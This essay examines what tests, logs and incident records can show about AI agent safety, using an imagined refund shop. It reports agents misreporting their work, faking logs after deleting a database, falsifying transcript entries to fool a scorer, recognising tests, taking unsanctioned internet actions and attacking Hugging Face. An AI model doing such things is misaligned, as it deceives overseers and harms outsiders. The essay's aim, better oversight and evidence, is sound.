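A program that has run for any length of time without failing has an even chance of failing before it has run for that long again. To have even odds of another billion hours without failure, an observer would first have to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

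By the same formula, after 30,000 clean and independent runs, the refund agent has only a one in three chance of handling the next 60,000 requests without a forbidden payment. This doesn't undermine the shop's claim, which allows a few failures. Supporting the stricter promise, a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of any forbidden payment in three months, would take about 1.8 billion clean runs. If a clerk needs a minute to grade each run, grading 30,000 runs takes 500 hours and grading 1.8 billion takes 30 million hours.

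Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem. In one data set that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Engineers find and remove the common faults early, which leaves the rare ones. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can show that it didn't. A shop that corrects its agent after a failed test therefore has to restart its count of runs without failures.

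Other evidence can add some confidence. If a developer's last ten products all met their targets and the observer had no prior opinion, the chance that the next one will is 11/12. Combining such a record with a clean test helps, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the combination still falls far short of supporting a claim of extreme reliability. One alternative they describe is to design the surroundings so that nobody has to depend on complex software being that reliable. The refund caps do this on a small scale.

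Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. Readers had often taken their earlier paper to set a fixed limit, which they denied. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. With enough runs, they argued, the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment and the judgement of right and wrong answers can be trusted. Tests of AI agents have already reached this point, because runs are easy to produce but hard to grade reliably.

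Some researchers try to forecast rare failures from smaller samples. A model that handles a query safely 99 times may still fail the hundredth time, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability of failure for every query in a sample and look at the highest values. They found that the highest probability rises in a regular way as the sample grows. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. The points lie close to a straight line, and the researchers extend this line to forecast the highest scores among much larger numbers of queries.

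In the main experiment, a model wrote requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. The researchers also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking and similar actions under the worst of many different instructions. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, though only for multiple-choice questions.

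These are good results for such small samples, but a factor of ten is the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the sample and that nobody adapts their queries to the model. Jones and colleagues tested it only up to about a thousand times the sample size. It also needs some failures. If all 300 of the shop's scenarios pass 100 times out of 100, every estimated probability is zero, so the method has no line to extend.

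A test that unsafe agents rarely pass can help even when more runs can't. In Kaur's example, an attempt to provoke a failure succeeds on 90% of risky systems and 10% of safe ones. One unsuccessful attempt is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean runs on an ordinary benchmark used to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000.

### How a good score can mislead

All these bounds apply only to the mix of requests in the test. Suppose the agent never fails on simple refunds but makes a forbidden payment on 1 in 500 orders that arrived in several parcels. If such orders make up 1% of the test, the overall failure rate is 1 in 50,000. If they make up 20% of real requests in December, the rate rises to 1 in 2,500, although the agent hasn't changed. Drawing the test requests at random from recent real ones is the best protection, but the sample won't include new kinds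 of request. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives bounds for agents on tasks with several steps, warns that certificates based on such bounds depend on assumptions that audits do not test.

Tasks and graders can also be wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) checked ten popular benchmarks for agents. Seven had faults in how they judged success, seven had faults in their tasks, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. The airline test in τ-bench included impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that couldn't be changed, and counted an empty reply as a correct refusal. An agent that did nothing scored 38% and beat one built on GPT-4o. On another benchmark, SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing a single task.

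An agent that did nothing would get a perfect safety score on the refund shop's test, so the shop should report how many legitimate refunds the agent completed as well as how many forbidden ones it issued.

Vendors can mislead by publishing only the tests their agents pass, but selection can also happen within a single test. Some runs crash, time out or never reach the risky step, and evaluators have to decide how to count them. In *ShellBench*, 711 runs failed every criterion of their task, and the analysis treats them as having left no files behind. The harnesses' average safety failure rates range from 14.5% to 17.5% with these runs included and from 14.3% to 14.7% without them, so nearly all the apparent difference between harnesses comes from these runs. The choice matters even more when a test records no failures. If the shop drops 300 crashed runs out of 30,000, a single forbidden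 payment among them would change its bound.

Attackers cause a different problem because they don't send requests at random. If one message in ten million fools the refund agent, a test of 30,000 random messages will almost certainly miss it, but a fraudster who finds it will send it every day. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite test can rule out an attacker who waits until the system has passed before interfering. In the paper's experiments, continued monitoring reduced security violations from 12 to about 4 per 24 tasks, but the agent also carried out fewer tasks.

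An agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. Singh tested how easily a language model can tell by giving it the aim of causing violations and a stream of unreliable hints about whether the assessment was still running. Its average estimate of the probability that the assessment had ended was 0.07 during the assessment and 0.74 afterwards. When the hints were generated by coin flips, the averages were 0.14 and 0.49. The model's estimates were therefore partly right even without any information, but the unreliable hints made them more accurate.

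Open signs that an agent recognizes a test seem to be less common in ordinary office tasks. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues found them in only one of twelve scenarios, booking a flight, and called them rare without giving a rate. When the booking site rejected a card, one agent decided that the site was a demonstration and looked for a test payment button. Another couldn't open the site, so it invented a reservation and added the flights to the user's calendar.

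This happened even though the testers had tried to make the environment convincing. They used the same kinds of tool connection that companies use, hid local web addresses and file paths, adjusted the dates, and left irrelevant material among the files. Testers usually respond to recognition by adding this kind of realism, but they can't be sure that it has stopped the agent recognising tests, because an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it. If the refund agent recognised half of its clean runs and was more careful in those, only the other half would count and the bound would double. If it recognised all of them, the runs would support no bound on its behaviour with real customers.

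### The same scenarios in two laboratories

In a joint test published in June 2026, Baek and colleagues at the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea examined whether agents leak sensitive data during routine work, when nobody is attacking them. Each institute designed six scenarios, such as welcoming a new employee or writing a public help page from internal records. Both institutes then ran all twelve scenarios ten times with each of the same three agent models, for 360 runs per institute. They shared the scoring criteria but built their test environments separately.

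A run was fully safe if it met every applicable safety criterion, and fully correct if it met every criterion for doing the task.

| Agent model and scenarios | Fully safe: Singapore's runs | Fully safe: Korea's runs | Safe and correct: Singapore's runs | Safe and correct: Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Singapore's scenarios | 51.7% | 56.7% | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| B, Singapore's scenarios | 100% | 98.3% | 58.3% | 35.0% |
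| C, Singapore's scenarios | 55.0% | 47.5% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| A, Korea's scenarios | 46.4% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B, Korea's scenarios | 60.0% | 52.9% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C, Korea's scenarios | 36.5% | 38.0% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

The institutes agreed fairly well on safety, although Baek and colleagues stress how much the scores varied and conclude that such tests are hard to reproduce. The institutes' rates of fully safe runs differed by at most 7.5 percentage points, a gap that chance alone would often produce with about 60 runs on each side. Both found model B the safest. The only large gap was in how often model B did the task correctly, 58.3% against 35.0%. The institutes also disagreed about which model met the most correctness criteria on Korea's scenarios.

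The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two wholly independent tests. Both institutes used the same additional model to play the user and grade the runs, so their results would share its blind spots. Their runs also differed in how often an agent got far enough to be at risk. When Korea ran its own scenarios, 19.1% of the safety criteria never applied to model C, often because it hadn't reached the relevant step. When Singapore ran the same scenarios, the figure was 2.5%.

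Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the automatic grader on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore and 95.6% in Korea. In one disputed case, an agent read only the titles of some reports, not the text that contained the secrets. The grader counted this as safe handling, but the reviewer said the run had not tested whether the agent could remove secrets.

Model B's perfect score on sixty runs in Singapore supports only a weak claim. Even if the runs were independent, the true failure rate could be as high as almost 5%. But they came from only six scenarios, and if runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.1, the upper bound rises to about 9%. When Korea ran the same scenarios, one run was not fully safe.

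In one scenario that closely resembles the shop's situation, an agent handling a refund saw that the company had marked the customer as a critical risk, and noted that it must not tell her. It then listed the risk markings in its message to her and reported that it hadn't revealed them. A grader who relied on the agent's report would have passed this run.

### 122 runs with the safeguards off

According to its *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models on simulated computer networks in July 2026 to measure how well they could solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer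 refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs, which is still compatible with a rate of nearly 7%.

The 9 out of 43 result is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 does such things for customers. AISI had switched off the developers' filters for dangerous cyber activity and deliberately left internet access open. It had no monitoring that could intervene during a run, and it hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, although agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real.

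The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity. The ten runs therefore provide less information about the rate than ten independent runs would.

The test shows that these models can behave this way without being asked, and a single case is enough to establish that. Estimating how often they would do so in normal use would require measuring how many of the actions the missing safeguards would have stopped, and how often customers set tasks that invite such actions. A clean result would have been easier to apply to normal use, because adding safeguards to an agent that behaves well without them should leave it at least as safe on the same tasks.

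### What a test report must disclose

For a clean sheet, a reader can combine the corrections in one line:

upper bound ≈ 3 × design effect ÷ (number of runs × share of failures the grader catches)

To fill this in, and to judge whether the answer applies to the product on offer, the reader needs the following from the report:

- the exact configuration, and which safeguards were on
- what counted as a failure
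- where the scenarios came from and how the testers chose them
- the number of scenarios, the runs of each, and the failures in each
- every run the testers left out, with the reason
- when they fixed the number of runs, and how many earlier tests they ran
- the confidence level of any bound they state
- how many planted failures the grader caught, and out of how many
- any signs that the agent recognised the test

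The report by Baek and colleagues covers much of this list well. It gives the number of runs, the runs they excluded, the criteria that never applied and how closely the grader agreed with people. But it calls the agents' models A, B and C, so buyers can't connect the results with a product. AISI names the two models that misbehaved, but nobody can buy them in the configurations it tested.

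## What logs can show and when to believe them

Once an agent has passed its tests and is dealing with customers, the evidence of what it did is in the logs that the harness and other software write as it works. A good log lets an outsider reconstruct any action without relying on the company's or the agent's account of it.

Suppose a clerk at the shop questions a $180 refund for a lamp. The customer ordered a lamp and a shade, which arrived in separate parcels, and asked for the refund on 13 July. The shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days of an item's delivery, and a manager must approve any refund above $150. The log holds eight kinds of information about the payment.

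| Information | Entry for this refund | What stays open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The one named in the shop's safety claim | Does the claim cover this refund? |
| Instruction | The shop's standing instructions and the customer's message, "Please refund the lamp" | What had anyone asked the agent to do? |
| Information received | Courier's record: lamp delivered 2 June, shade delivered 1 July | Was the courier wrong, or did the agent misuse a correct record? |
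| Human approval | Manager approved $180 to this customer; her screen showed "delivered 1 July" | What did she approve, and on what information? |
| Tool call | Request to pay this customer $180 | What did the agent try to do? |
| Permission decision | Allowed; the day's total rose from $9,340 to $9,520 | Did the payment service apply the caps? |
| Result | Payment service returned a payment number | Did the payment go through? |
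| Time | A separate time for each entry, from 10:41:16 to 10:42:09 | Did the approval come before the payment? |

The clerk is right to object. The lamp had arrived 41 days before the request, so the policy forbade the refund, and the payment counts against the shop's claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000. The courier's dates were correct, but the agent applied the shade's date to the lamp and put that date on the manager's screen. The payment service worked as designed, because the payment was within both caps. The shop should show its managers the courier's record instead of the agent's summary.

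If the log held only the word "approved", the manager would look careless. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs have this weakness. They record inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions, but many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible for what and from how people exercised oversight.

The log doesn't show why the agent picked the wrong date. The shop can rerun the agent a hundred times with the same configuration and inputs and count how often the mistake recurs, but only if it has saved them.

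### How a hash chain exposes a later edit

A shop that wanted to hide the mistake could change the courier's date in the log. Engineers guard against this with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short value. The same text always gives the same value, and nobody has a practical way to find a different text that gives it too. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers the entry together with the hash before it. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, define an agent's log in this way:

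hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function, eᵢ is the type, time and content of the event, and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash.

In a toy example, each hash is computed by multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the refund amount, and keeping the last three digits. The chain starts from zero, and somebody later changes the second refund from $180 to $18.

| Refund | Hash in the original log | Hash recalculated after the edit |
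|---|---|---|
| $40 | 040 | 040 |
| $180, later changed to $18 | 460 | 298 |
| $25 | 245 | 111 |

If the forger changes only the amount, the stored hash of 460 no longer matches the entry. If he replaces that hash with 298, the next entry's hash no longer matches, because it was calculated from 460. So he has to recalculate every hash from the edit to the end of the log.

The hashing rule is public, so anyone who can write to the whole log can rebuild the chain in moments, and the result will look flawless. Ng and colleagues argue that anyone forging a hash-chained log must also forge the verifier, but this is true only if the verifier has a hash that the forger can't alter.

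So the shop has to hand over a hash before anyone has a motive to change the log. Each evening it could send the last hash, here 245, to a timestamping service, which signs the number together with the date. If the shop later produces a log whose last hash is 111, anyone can see that it differs from the log that existed that evening. The last hash depends on all the earlier ones, so sending that one number protects the whole day's log. With a real hash function, the service can't learn anything useful about the customers from it.

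This protection begins only when the shop sends the hash to an outsider. If the hash is timestamped once a day at midnight, the shop can rewrite that day's entries until then. With hourly timestamps, it has at most an hour. A mismatch shows that something changed, but not what. To find that out, another party needs a full copy of the log, which means trusting that party with the customers' data. If several outsiders hold hashes, they should compare them, since the shop could keep two chains and show different ones to different outsiders.

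### Events that never reached the log

A hash chain can't reveal events that were never recorded. If the agent issues a voucher through a tool that the harness doesn't log, every hash still matches. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the missing event never received a number.

Comparing the log with a record that someone else keeps for their own reasons can reveal such gaps, and it doesn't require trusting the agent. For example, the shop's bank lists every payment from the shop's account. A payment that appears on the bank statement but not in the log is a gap, and a logged payment that the bank never made is a false entry.

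A bank statement only shows transactions, though. If the agent emails a customer's home address to a stranger, the shop needs the mail server's list of sent messages instead. Some harms leave no outside record at all. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier which independent record it compares its log with for each kind of harm in the safety claim.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's word

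Ng and colleagues distinguish hard from soft evidence. Evidence is hard if a fixed procedure can check it against something outside the agent, without access to the agent's internal state, and soft if it depends on the model's own text being correct. A coding agent's report that its program works is soft evidence, while the result of rerunning the tests is hard evidence. In the lamp case, the bank record is hard evidence that $180 left the account. The agent's note that the customer was "within the return window" is soft evidence, and it was wrong.

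Agents do give false reports. The refund agent in the Singapore and Korea tests, for example, misreported the customer's risk markings. In a worse case that Ng and colleagues describe, a coding agent deleted a database during a freeze on changes, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs that hid the deletion.

Researchers collected 32 cases, one of them disputed, in which an AI system claimed success although its work was invented, broken, incomplete or harmful. For each case, they identified the smallest check that would have exposed the false claim. Looking up a citation would have been enough in eight cases, a captured log in eight and a test run in seven. The other nine needed a human approval, a look at the state of an outside system, or a screenshot. Because the researchers chose claims already known to be false, the counts don't show how many false reports such checks would catch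 in daily use. The checks can also come too late to prevent harm, since checking a database after an agent reports success can expose the false claim but doesn't restore lost data.

Their remedy is a harness that does not accept a job as finished until it has verified the required evidence. Few products seem to have one. Ng and colleagues examined the public documentation of 12 agent systems: 11 products or tools and one benchmark. Eleven of the 12 captured the output of the agent's tools and seven kept structured logs, but only two documented a check of evidence before accepting work as done. Four more had partial checks. The two were GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which submits its changes for automatic tests and review, and the benchmark, OSWorld.

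An audit of documentation can't establish what the software does. A company may check evidence without describing the check publicly, or describe a check that works badly. GitHub's check depends largely on tests written by the customer's developers, so two customers of the same product could get very different protection. The 12 systems aren't a random sample, and most write code or operate computers, so the result is weak evidence about refund agents.

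Hard evidence can be wrong too, as Ng and colleagues acknowledge, because the test that produced it may be unreliable. It also covers only what somebody thought to check.

Soft evidence still has some value. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and Ng and colleagues class this text as soft because it may not reflect what drives the agent's behaviour. Both safe and unsafe agents might write "I am following the policy", so that sentence hardly changes the odds that the agent is safe. A safe agent would rarely write "I know this is forbidden, but I'll do it anyway", so an admission like that is much stronger evidence that the agent is unsafe. Such admissions were an important part of the record in an investigation of OpenAI's agents in 2026.

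### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three investigators learned from six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research.

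OpenAI gave the investigators two main sets of records. One was a copy of 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised on a shared server. Many entries were fragments, which the investigators pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

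The investigators established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They matched messages with the agents that wrote and read them to work out how the agents had divided up the work and in what order things had happened. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate these from timestamps elsewhere in the text. They tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them. The median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

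To estimate how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the uncertainty is about six percentage points either way. The check couldn't detect communication outside the board, and some agents did exchange files through other services. Scans of the transcripts suggested that this was a small minority of the communication.

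About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST" because the agent had arranged for a different command to run instead. The agents did this to be able to fool an automatic scorer that they expected to read their transcripts. A hash chain would have preserved these entries unchanged, because they were already false when the software wrote them. Ng and colleagues maintain that a complete, tamper-evident log reflects an agent's behaviour accurately, unlike the agent's self-report. That holds only if the agent can't interfere with the software that writes the log.

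All the falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious experiments. They couldn't rule out subtler falsifications, or later changes to the message board. OpenAI had reported that by 19 July, agents had administrator rights on the system that held the board. It made the copy of the board on 20 July. If OpenAI had given somebody else a hash of the board every evening, the investigators could have checked whether earlier entries had changed.

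The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators saw no sign that the agents doing the analysis had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have detected a lie.

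The agents' written reasoning changed the account of their motive. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, recovered from logs on an outside server. Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. This second account is probably closer to the truth, because the agents had little reason to disguise their reasoning. They wrote openly about cheating and seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't read what they wrote.

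### How far the investigators depended on OpenAI

OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went or how the behaviour arose in training. The last is a large omission because, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had wanted independent investigators to look for causes in training.

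The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each set of data. On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for the name of the message board. They checked that this set was nearly complete. They noticed no sign that anyone had removed passages from the transcripts, but they had to rely on OpenAI's statement that nobody had.

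OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues took no payment beyond the free model access and stand by their conclusions, but they admit they worried while editing that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, criticised OpenAI for imposing such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States.

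The link between OpenAI's agents and the attack has firmer support because two companies kept separate records, and neither could have produced the match between them by editing its own log. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already detected the theft of two of these credentials and replaced them. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account on the outside service.

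Records don't help if nobody acts on them. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI says that its current system, which monitors the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI already knew the signs of this incident when it made that judgement, so the claim is weaker evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar one.

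### What European law requires

Some companies will soon be legally required to keep logs. Under *Article 12* of the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as lifts. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the earlier deadlines, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

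The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The rule, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, sets a minimum of six months unless other laws, especially data protection laws, provide otherwise. *Record-Keeping*, draft guidance from the company Bauer Group, gives the same minimum for businesses that use the systems.

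*Record-keeping*, a guide to the duty, notes that the Act doesn't specify which data to record and leaves companies to work this out from the system's purpose and risks. Articles 12 and 19 don't mention hash chains or outside copies, so a company could probably comply with a log it can rewrite. The refund agent most likely isn't a high-risk system, in which case these articles wouldn't apply and the shop would be keeping its log for its own benefit and its customers'.

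### Showing part of a log

The log that would settle the lamp dispute also contains the customer's name, purchases and messages. Other entries might mention an illness or a divorce, because customers explain why they want refunds. The shop may also want to hide its fraud rules, which fraudsters could use. It therefore needs a way to show some entries without revealing the rest or giving outsiders reason to suspect that it has doctored them.

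Hashes also let the shop disclose only part of a record. The shop hashes each field separately and builds the chain from those hashes. It can then reveal the courier's dates but supply only the hash of the customer's name, and an outsider can still check the whole chain. The shop must add a long random number to each field before hashing it, because otherwise people could guess what the hash conceals. For example, there are only 20,000 possible refunds between one cent and $200, and a computer can try them all almost instantly.

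The same method makes it easier to delete personal data. The shop can erase a customer's address and its random number but keep the hash, and the chain will still pass verification. In practice, nobody can recover the address from the remaining hash, though lawyers may disagree about whether the hash counts as personal data.

If the log is long, the shop can arrange the hashes in a tree instead of a chain. It hashes them in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left, which it deposits with an outsider. To prove that an entry belongs to a month's log of 20,000 entries, it then needs to supply only that entry and at most 15 hashes.

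The shop could still choose flattering entries, so the outsider should pick them at random after the shop has lodged its final hash. If 300 random entries from the three months all prove correct, the share of bad entries is probably below 1%. That is useful evidence that the log is accurate, but 1% of 60,000 requests is 600, and if the shop's claim is true, there were at most about six forbidden payments. To count those, somebody has to check every payment. An auditor could run her own program over the full log on the shop's computers and take away only the totals.

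When the text itself contains secrets, an investigator can read everything and publish only part of it. Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty, so they paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. They also stated at the top of the published report that, apart from the omissions they had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can't check that statement, but the people who made it had seen the missing text and didn't work for OpenAI.

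## What incident records and time in use can show

The refund agent's log contains everything the agent did, but an incident record lists only the events that somebody noticed and decided to count as failures. When a supplier reports "no incidents", a buyer needs to know what the supplier counts as an incident, how much customers used the agent, and what share of failures anyone would have noticed.

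Changing the definition of an incident can improve the record without improving the agent. The shop counts every payment that its written policy forbids. If it counted only the forbidden payments it failed to recover, it could lower the number by asking customers for the money back. The amount of use, or exposure, matters too, since no failures in 60,000 requests is much better evidence than no failures in 600.

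The strength of an incident record also depends on how many failures people notice, which is easier to forget. Suppose the shop records no forbidden payments in three months and 60,000 requests, but its clerks notice only half of all forbidden payments. Missed failures weaken the record just as an imperfect grader weakens a test, so it counts as only 30,000 clean requests. That is just enough to support the claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests lead to a forbidden payment. If the clerks noticed only one forbidden payment in twenty, the record would support only a claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000. If they never checked refunds, a clean record would be no evidence of safety.

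However, the shop's claim covers those same three months. Its record supports only 1 in 3,300 after the first month and 1 in 6,700 after the second, and reaches 1 in 10,000 on the day the claim expires. Until then the shop has to rely on its tests. Afterwards it can use the record to support a claim about the next three months, provided that the agent and its customers stay much the same.

Incident records can reveal a flaw sooner than they can support a claim of safety. An agent that made a forbidden payment on 1 request in 1,000 would make about 20 such payments in the first month, and the clerks would notice about ten. Real requests are also more varied than the shop's test scenarios, so a month of use may reveal a flaw that the test missed.

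### Why the supplier with more incidents may be safer

Suppose a buyer is comparing two suppliers of refund agents that define a failure in the same way.

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded failures | 3 | 30 |
| Requests handled | 60,000 | 300,000 |
| Share of failures noticed | 5% | 75% |
| Estimated failures | 60 | 40 |
| Estimated rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 7,500 |

Supplier B has ten times as many recorded failures and a much safer agent. A buyer who chose by the first row would pick the less safe agent and give both suppliers a reason to stop looking for failures. But a long record doesn't prove that a supplier is candid, because an agent that fails constantly will produce one too. The buyer needs the figure in the third row, which suppliers rarely know unless they have set out to measure it.

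They can do so by planting errors, as testers do to check a grader. At the shop, a supervisor adds 40 forbidden payments to the list the clerks review, without moving any money, and counts how many they flag. If they flag 20, the best estimate is that they catch half of all forbidden payments, but the true share could be as low as about 36%. At that share, the three clean months support only the claim that at most 1 in 7,200 payments is forbidden. Because this figure combines two 95% bounds, the overall confidence could be as low as 90%. The planted errors must also be as hard to spot as real ones. Any clerk would question a $180 refund on a $20 lamp, but fewer would notice that the agent had used the shade's delivery date for the lamp.

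A random audit can find failures that the usual checks miss. Suppose the shop's record lists two forbidden payments, and an accountant who rechecks 1,500 random requests finds three others. The true total is then probably around 120. Even allowing for chance in such a small sample, it is probably at least 25, so the record is missing most of the failures. If the accountant had found no forbidden payments in the sample, that alone would only support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 500.

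Near misses are failures that a safeguard caught in time. For the shop, a near miss would be a refund that broke the policy but was refused by a manager. Near misses are usually more common than completed failures, so a change in their number shows up earlier. A supplier whose record contains failures but no near misses probably isn't looking for them, since it would be odd if the safeguards had never stopped anything. A rise in near misses can mean that the agent has got worse or that staff have got better at noticing them. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots since 1976, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. This produces many reports, but NASA warns that they can't show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

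Complaints from outside are the hardest evidence for a supplier to suppress, but they come only from people harmed by an error. A customer will complain if he is wrongly refused a refund but not if he receives $180 he wasn't owed, so the shop could make hundreds of forbidden payments without a single complaint. The shop would learn more from the lamp's manufacturer, which may refuse to credit it for a lamp that was returned too late.

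Comparing two separate sources can give an estimate of how many failures both missed. Suppose the clerks find 12 forbidden payments, the manufacturers' refusals point to 10, and 4 appear on both lists. The clerks found 4 of the manufacturers' 10, which suggests that they catch about 40% of failures, so their 12 are part of a total of about 30. The two lists together contain 18, which leaves about 12 that nobody found. The estimate assumes that the sources are independent. If both tend to catch the same glaring errors, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low.

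### How self-driving cars are compared with human drivers

Safety evidence from use is best developed for self-driving cars, but raw counts mislead there too. Most U.S. crash reports about driver-assistance systems concern Teslas, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile.

In a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a developer's fleet would have to drive to show that it was safe. They first used the same calculation as the shop did for its tests, with miles in place of requests. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.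 Since no fleet will be perfect, Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed when some failures occur.

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
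| Rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The hundred cars would need about 500 years to drive the last mileage given for deaths. Showing an improvement of 5% would raise the requirement to 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and recommended pilot schemes with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

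In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, a researcher who had reworked the problem with colleagues objected that the calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. Anyone who builds such a car takes precautions that justify some confidence before it is driven, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to that confidence. He conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove. The refund shop also starts with some confidence, based on its proven caps and its test results.

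The required mileage also falls sharply if the improvement is large. If a fleet's injury rate were 80% below the human rate instead of 20%, an exact version of the calculation would give about 8 million miles instead of 161 million.

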